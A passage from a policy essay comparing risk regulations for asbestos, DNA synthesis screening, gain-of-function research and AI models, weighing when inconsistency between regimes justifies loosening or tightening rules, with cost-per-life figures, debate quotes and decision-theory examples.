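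The judges in that case also compared EPA's workplace limit of 2 parts per million with OSHA's longstanding limit of 25, and asked why workers needed the lower one. The gap could just as well mean that OSHA's limit is too high. But only EPA's limit was under review, so EPA had to defend its number. Courts are therefore more likely to loosen the stricter rule than to tighten the other one, whatever the evidence about the risk.

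The cost of the asbestos ban has fallen. Olin, one of the few American companies still using chrysotile to make chlorine, had been moving to other methods and dropped its lawsuit against the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. In May 2026 the trade associations dropped one of their three claims because the affected companies already complied. The 1991 court accepted that a ban can lead companies to invent substitutes, but it would not let EPA rely on substitutes that did not yet exist. Cost estimates for a strict rule are often least reliable just before the rule takes effect.

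### Marginal risk and AI

People who want lighter rules for AI models usually make a better argument than the toothpick comparison. They argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. This argument does compare alternatives in one decision, because it concerns what would change if the rule were weaker.

One argument for loosening holds that restricting a model that repeats what is in textbooks and on the internet protects nobody, because the model adds almost nothing. California's SB 53 adopts a form of this argument by excluding information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Company frameworks do too. Meta's, from February 2025, reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. OpenAI's, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases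 a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promises to remain more protective than the competitor.

The other version of the argument concerns where to put the controls. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defenses against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter can check the link and the sender. The biological equivalent is to check DNA orders instead of conversations with AI models. The White House took a similar approach in 2026, when it imposed screening duties on DNA suppliers and exempted most computational design from its research policy.

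The evidence gives the first version some support. In Active Site's trial, AI did not significantly help novices in the laboratory, but the trial was small and the models it tested are now out of date. Treating its result as a reason to have no rule would be what Hansson calls the proof-seeking fallacy, the inference that nobody should act against a danger until science has proved it. He points out that scientists have good reasons to avoid false alarms, but for someone managing a risk, missing a real danger is often the worse error.

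A more basic difficulty is choosing the baseline. If "available elsewhere" includes other companies' models, each company can cite the others' models to justify its own. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each makes a successful attack 10% likelier than the best tool available before it. Each increase looks small, but together they make a successful attack 61% likelier (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

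Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a company deciding alone, since it cannot control its competitors, but a poor one for a legislature, which can require safeguards from all of them. A legislature should compare a world where every covered model has safeguards with one where none does. The exception is a model whose weights are already public or whose developer is beyond the law's reach. No law can withdraw such a model, and rules for weaker models then achieve little.

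The argument for replacing controls on AI models with DNA checks at the supply point depends on how good those checks are. Today they are incomplete, since the new US policy leaves out private buyers and old synthesizers. If AI models can also design sequences that screening tools miss, as NIST has warned, they would weaken the safeguard meant to replace controls on them. DNA checks also do nothing about cyberattacks, chemical weapons or models that escape control, so at best they justify lighter rules against biological misuse.

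Even for that kind, two imperfect safeguards in a row stop more attempts than one. Better screening does reduce what model safeguards add, so the supply-point argument will be stronger once suppliers screen all orders and tests show that the screening works. The Belfer Center drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts when it recommended managing models and laboratories as one system.

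The asbestos case suggests some caution about requiring an AI regulator to show that every lighter measure would fail, including measures at the DNA supplier. That requirement would resemble the "least burdensome" test. EPA failed that test on asbestos despite having decades of studies, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

### When loosening follows

A comparison with a larger risk is a good reason to loosen a rule only if errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the gap. The estimates for the asbestos pipe ban meet this condition fairly well. Even if EPA had missed nine tenths of the lives the ban would save but none of the costs, the ban would have cost $4 million to $8 million per life, still around or above the $3 million to $7 million that Tengs cited as the value Americans place on a life. The estimates for the gasket ban do not. Without an exposure method that nobody had a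 chance to challenge, EPA's estimate of lives saved falls from 32 to fewer than seven and the cost per life rises from $6–8 million to about $31–39 million, so whether the ban was reasonable or wasteful depended on a single disputed method.

Estimates of the risk from research on modified influenza are too far apart to show that the funding ban is stricter than the risk warrants. Scientists who want the ban relaxed would do better to argue from particular experiments. Gryphon's finding that most modifications would leave a virus less dangerous than the 1918 strain is useful for this, because it compares one experiment with another and does not require an absolute probability.

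Loosening the stricter regime will also save the lives that the argument promises only if the savings go toward reducing the other risk. This requirement, which is Heinzerling's point about money that nobody could move, rules out most private compliance costs. The argument can still hold in some cases within a single agency. The new review body for dangerous research, for example, has to review risky projects and may also audit researchers who attest that their work is safe. If audits of plainly harmless work delayed those reviews, cutting the audits would free the same experts to review more dangerous proposals.

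A rule can be too expensive even if the money saved by loosening it would go back to a company's customers. The ban on asbestos shingles probably was too expensive, at $72 million to $106 million per life saved. But that judgment depends on what a life is worth, not on how strict other regimes are.

Loosening a regime is easiest to justify when a requirement has no effect. Dropping a requirement that prevents no deaths causes none, whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.005% or 1%. Plausible examples are filling in near-identical paperwork for both EPA and OSHA, and an AI filter that blocks explanations found in any school biology book. Another is a pause on research that the reviewers would have approved, which can be fixed by carrying out the reviews.

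However, if a duty fails because officials do not enforce it or because people can easily avoid it, removing it may be the wrong response. EPA told the court in 1991 that milder workplace rules for asbestos would not work, partly because nobody would enforce them properly. The judges answered that the solution to poor enforcement was better enforcement. Similarly, the screening duty on federal grantees does little to stop a person who can order from an unlisted supplier, but dropping it would not make that supplier start screening and would let other suppliers stop.

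## Whether inconsistency justifies tightening the looser regime

People can use a gap between two regimes to argue for tightening the looser one. The European Union requires a shop to check the identity and intended use of any business that buys concentrated hydrogen peroxide. No American law requires a DNA supplier to make the same checks on a company without federal grants. On this argument, governments that accept the cost of the first check should accept the cost of the second, because a virus could kill far more people than a homemade bomb.

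Hansson lists a bare version of this reasoning as the converse sheer size fallacy. In outline:

1. People do not accept X.
2. Y is a larger risk than X.
3. Therefore people should not accept Y.

Inconsistency between two regimes doesn't by itself justify tightening the looser one. EPA no longer accepts asbestos in replacement brakes, and car crashes kill far more people than those brakes did, but that doesn't mean the government should ban cars, because driving is so useful.

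The stricter regime may be too strict. The ban on asbestos shingles probably was, since a government could not afford to spend as much per life saved on every larger risk. A tool that works in the stricter regime may also do little in the looser one. Officials can make a chlorine site safer by limiting the quantity stored there, but limiting the quantity of a virus achieves much less because viruses multiply.

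Someone who wants a rule tightened has to show that tightening it further would avert deaths at a cost people are willing to pay. In one respect this is easier than arguing for loosening, because a stricter rule that works averts deaths directly, whereas a looser rule saves lives only if somebody spends the savings on reducing another risk.

### The open letter on DNA screening

On June 3, 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. They want suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of synthesizers, to check sequences and verify customers. Suppliers would also record every order, including orders that look harmless on their own, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the main organizers were two think tanks, the Institute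 for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

FAI's published list of signatories includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Four executives of Twist Bioscience, one of the largest DNA suppliers, also signed, as did people from smaller suppliers such as Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM. In 2009 ATUM, then called DNA2.0, backed a purely automated check that critics considered too weak.

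The signers' case for screening relies less on AI than the news coverage suggested. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described a warning that AI makes it "too easy" to create bioweapons. The signers wrote that AI now outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and that knowledge barriers may erode. But they called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This let people who disagree about AI sign the same text. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that defenses against misuse belong downstream of the model, signed alongside Dario Amodei, whose company later delayed a training run for safety reasons.

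The signers argue for strict DNA rules because ordering is a step at which someone can stop an attacker, screening disrupts little, and many suppliers already do it. They also avoid the converse fallacy of arguing that DNA rules should be strict because other rules are. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said she signed because voluntary measures leave gaps, though she regards screening as one of several layers of protection.

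The AI executives were asking for rules that other companies would mostly pay for. The executives may also benefit, because better screening by suppliers weakens the case for strict rules on their own models. This does not make the request wrong, and the DNA companies that would bear the cost also signed it.

Three weeks later, a Senate letter to the White House science office (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) cited the open letter and warned that some providers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records. The November policy requires both, but only of suppliers that want to sell to federal grantees. Congress has not passed either of the pending screening bills.

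### Sandwiches and AI

A more popular argument compares AI with food. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has often repeated the comparison. He told Fortune (2025) that AI was the only US industry making powerful technology that was "less regulated than sandwiches—basically not regulated at all". In the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, he compared AI companies with restaurants instead.

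New York checks taco carts more strictly than AI models before they can be sold. It requires a license, a food safety course and a health inspection before anyone can sell from a taco cart, according to the Times Union commentary *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025). From January 2027 the state will require large AI developers to register, but it will not assess the safety of their models before release.

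Calling AI "basically not regulated at all" was an exaggeration even in December 2025. California had already passed SB 53, the European rules applied to American companies that sold models in Europe, and people could sue over harm under ordinary liability law. The maximum fines for AI companies in California and Europe are also much larger than those a sandwich shop is likely to face, although food businesses face stricter checks in advance.

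In a late-2025 debate, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark defended the comparison against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who later signed the DNA letter. Ball replied that governments over-regulate sandwiches, at least in some ways. He added that the restaurant probably uses computers to get its ham delivered, and that nobody regulates them for that purpose because they are general-purpose tools. Regulators who approve products in advance usually check specific properties, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and do not ask for proof that a plane will never crash. A kitchen inspector likewise knows to check refrigerators and hand-washing, but AI regulators do not yet have an equivalent list.

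Tegmark answered that companies could supply the evidence, as drug companies do in clinical trials, which can reveal harms that no regulator had thought of. He cited thalidomide, which he said had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is more than 10,000 worldwide, and the United States escaped most of the harm because its drug regulator withheld approval. The accurate history supports his case for prior approval better than his version does. However, an ordinary trial with a few thousand patients can detect a common side effect but could not measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

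He also asked why the government restricts gain-of-function research in biology but not "digital gain of function research", by which he meant using AI to build more capable AI. The comparison gives his argument little support, because the American restriction on biology is mainly a condition on federal money. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar rule for AI would let them continue.

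Food may be regulated more strictly than AI for reasons that have little to do with anyone's view of the risks. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet, in *Why is AI so unregulated*, suggests that regulating numbers on a computer feels unnatural to most people. One reader replied that banking is heavily regulated even though it mostly happens online, and that new industries usually start with few rules. If either explanation is right, lawmakers never compared the risks of AI and food, so the looser rules on AI do not show that they judged its risk to be small.

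### Deaths that nobody can predict

Ball conceded that liability law works badly for rare disasters. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion in damage, a court could bankrupt the developer and still leave most victims uncompensated.

Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* that people usually take more care to protect predictable statistical lives than unpredictable ones, even when the expected number of deaths is the same, and that there is no ethical reason for the difference. Statistical lives are predictable when analysts can forecast the number of deaths fairly accurately, as with road accidents. They are unpredictable when the threat is an event that will probably never happen but could kill many people.

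Part of their explanation is that common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. If a disaster happens once a century on average, there is a 60% chance that 50 years of records contain none, in which case an analyst who only counted past disasters would put the risk at zero.

The other part concerns incentives. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It would refuse to spend $2 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger. Officials have a similar incentive, since there is a 96% chance that a disaster with a 1% yearly chance will not happen during a four-year term.

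Deaths that individual decision-makers cannot predict can be predictable for society as a whole. If 1,000 companies each ran that 1 in 1,000 risk, few managers would ever see a disaster, but the country should expect about one a year. Lipsitch and his coauthors therefore call underprotection a market failure and suggest correcting it through regulation or compulsory liability insurance. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, summarized the paper as arguing that society may underinvest in preventing large, improbable catastrophes.

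This is the best support for tightening, because it gives a reason to think the looser regime is the mistaken one. It applies more to epidemics and AI than to ordinary chemical accidents, which kill a roughly steady number of people each year.

Insurance would correct only part of the problem. Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, asked reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, whether they would cover such research. They said they would, but not for losses large enough to threaten their own survival. Pielke cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the economic cost of COVID-19 and a figure of $638 billion for the whole reinsurance market's capital, which would have covered about 4% of that cost. An insurer could still give careless laboratories a reason to improve by charging them more.

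Critics can answer that the public often makes the opposite mistake and overpays to remove small risks. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) surveyed Americans about traces of prescription drugs in drinking water, a chemical in plastic bottles and a weed killer. Respondents were willing to pay an average of about $150 a year to eliminate each one, and $157 for the drugs. If a life is worth $10 million, paying $157 makes sense only if the drugs kill more than 5,000 Americans a year, about as many as die from injuries at work. The World Health Organization found that the doses in drinking water were typically less than a thousandth of the smallest effective dose.

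The calculation overstates the mistake because it compares a household's payment with the risk to one person. With 2.5 people per household, it implies about 2,000 deaths a year, still far more than the evidence supports. Overreaction can also influence policy. Viscusi and colleagues cite a sample of 99 toxic waste sites where the median cleanup cost $10.9 billion per case of cancer prevented.

The two findings are compatible because householders worried about their own tap water can demand too much protection, while companies whose mistakes would harm strangers provide too little. The surveys also concern everyday exposures that would cause a fairly steady number of deaths if they were harmful, so they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. But underprotection is only a tendency. Lipsitch's theory suggests that rules on gain-of-function research would be lax, yet the US government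 has banned federal funding for the most dangerous kind. Anyone who uses the theory therefore still has to check whether a particular rule is too lax.

### What tighter rules cost

Most of the cost of DNA screening falls on suppliers and on scientists with legitimate orders. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* supports mandatory screening but concedes that false alarms make it more expensive.

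Part of the burden comes from the lack of a clear rule. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and their customers for *Competitive Compliance*, and nearly all said the biggest burden was not knowing what counts as adequate screening. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists did not know which orders a company would flag or what documents would clear them. A uniform standard would reduce this burden even while making the law stricter. Hovde and colleagues also suggest giving approved screeners the list of institutions registered to work with select agents, so that researchers who have already shown a legitimate need could skip some checks.

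They argue more broadly that uniform rules help competition. Careful suppliers would no longer lose business to rivals that skip screening, foreign companies selling to Americans would face the same duties, and steady demand would attract new screening firms. They doubt that large suppliers could use the rules to shut out small ones, the danger Mehta and Hopkins warned of. About four companies control much of the bulk market because they manufacture cheaply, while dozens of smaller ones sell long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening software is also available.

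This is persuasive for specialist suppliers but less so for a small company selling ordinary DNA, which would still have to pay experts to review flagged orders even if the software were free. Hovde and Weathers work for an advocacy group that wants the mandate, and their evidence comes largely from interviews. Still, several smaller suppliers signed the open letter, which suggests they do not expect the rules to ruin them.

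Regulatory capture, in which companies or interest groups use a regulator for their own ends, is a greater danger with AI because AI threatens so many existing businesses. Ball expects that a licensing agency created to prevent catastrophes would come under pressure to consider job losses too. Established industries could then use the agency to block competitors whose products endanger nobody. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the grounds for refusing a license to a short list of severe harms, though a later Congress could lengthen the list.

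Stricter rules also need staff. Stewart described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would gain new powers under the SAFE AI Act, as "under-resourced and over-burdened". Without more staff, those powers could go largely unused, like much of EPA's authority to inspect chemical plants.

On a narrow measure, mandatory DNA screening appears to be worth its cost. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. If the benefits are proportional to the risk, they cover the costs as long as the true risk is at least 29% of what the analysts assumed. That margin is modest, given that forecasts of human-caused epidemics differ 200-fold.

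### When mistakes cannot be undone

Underestimating the risk can do more harm than overestimating it. If the true risk is a tenth of what the British analysts assumed, each £1 spent on screening brings 35p in benefits, a net loss of 65p. If it is ten times what they assumed, each £1 brings £35. Someone who thinks the two errors equally likely should favor screening, because the money wasted cannot exceed what the rule costs, while the losses from an epidemic have no such limit.

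Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. Deaths in a chemical accident are irreversible, but regulators can close the plant, learn what went wrong and protect everyone else. They cannot recall a virus that has begun to spread or an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can usually relax a rule that proves too strict, although some losses remain, such as a research team that has broken up.

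Viscusi and colleagues trace the economic version of this argument to a 1974 model by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In a hypothetical example, an activity would earn $10 billion in each of two decades but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $150 billion of permanent damage however briefly it ran. Allowing it at once has an expected gain of $20 billion − $15 billion = $5 billion. If the government instead waits a decade while researchers find out whether the activity is dangerous, it forgoes the first $10 billion but then allows the activity only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion. Waiting is therefore better, even though allowing the activity at once also has a positive expected gain.

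This depends on someone learning something during the wait. If the only way to learn is to run the activity, the government faces the same 10% risk in the second decade with only $10 billion left to earn. Allowing the activity then would lose an expected $5 billion, so the government would never allow it and would gain nothing, which is worse than allowing it at once.

Viscusi and colleagues defend a more symmetrical approach, accepting the Arrow and Fisher result but denying that irreversibility always favors holding back. For example, it can make sense to build a highway bridge larger than current traffic requires, because widening it later is expensive. The same reasoning can favor stricter rules as well as lighter ones. A government might require screening in new DNA synthesizers now because refitting them later would cost more.

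They add that uncertainty can be an advantage when people face a risk repeatedly. For example, two technologies might each have an estimated 50% chance of getting through a decade without a final disaster. The 50% is well established for one, while the true chance for the other could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. Getting through the first decade is evidence that the uncertain technology is safer than estimated, so its estimated chance for the next decade rises to two thirds. Its chance of getting through both decades is therefore 33%, against 25% for the well-understood one.

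The arithmetic is correct, but it compares one dangerous technology with another. A government deciding whether to license AI or fund a risky experiment can usually wait or proceed on a smaller scale instead. Viscusi and colleagues also recommend using average estimates of risk instead of the worst plausible ones. For rare epidemics, this restrains caution less than it sounds, because the average of the three forecasts considered earlier was higher than the middle one.

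Ball expects AI standards to develop gradually over a decade or more, as people use the technology and learn from demonstrated harms. Tegmark agrees that this approach worked for cars and fire, but argues that it fails for technologies like hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many. He puts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in that group.

Both positions can lead to what Hansson calls the delay fallacy, the inference that no one should decide now because waiting would bring more knowledge. In the excerpts that Curry reprinted, Hansson points out that we can always expect to know more later, so the argument can postpone a decision forever. People can use it to delay a rule on AI until someone proves the danger, or an experiment until someone proves it safe.

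Measures that produce knowledge while the activity continues are the easiest to defend, whether the greater risk is regulating too little or too much. A duty to record DNA orders or report AI security breaches costs little and can be repealed, and the records would help to show whether a stricter rule was worthwhile. A licensing system is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it costs more and may be difficult to remove once companies have built their businesses around it. Its supporters have to argue that a first disaster would be too large to learn from, and comparisons with food safety rules cannot establish how large the harm would be.
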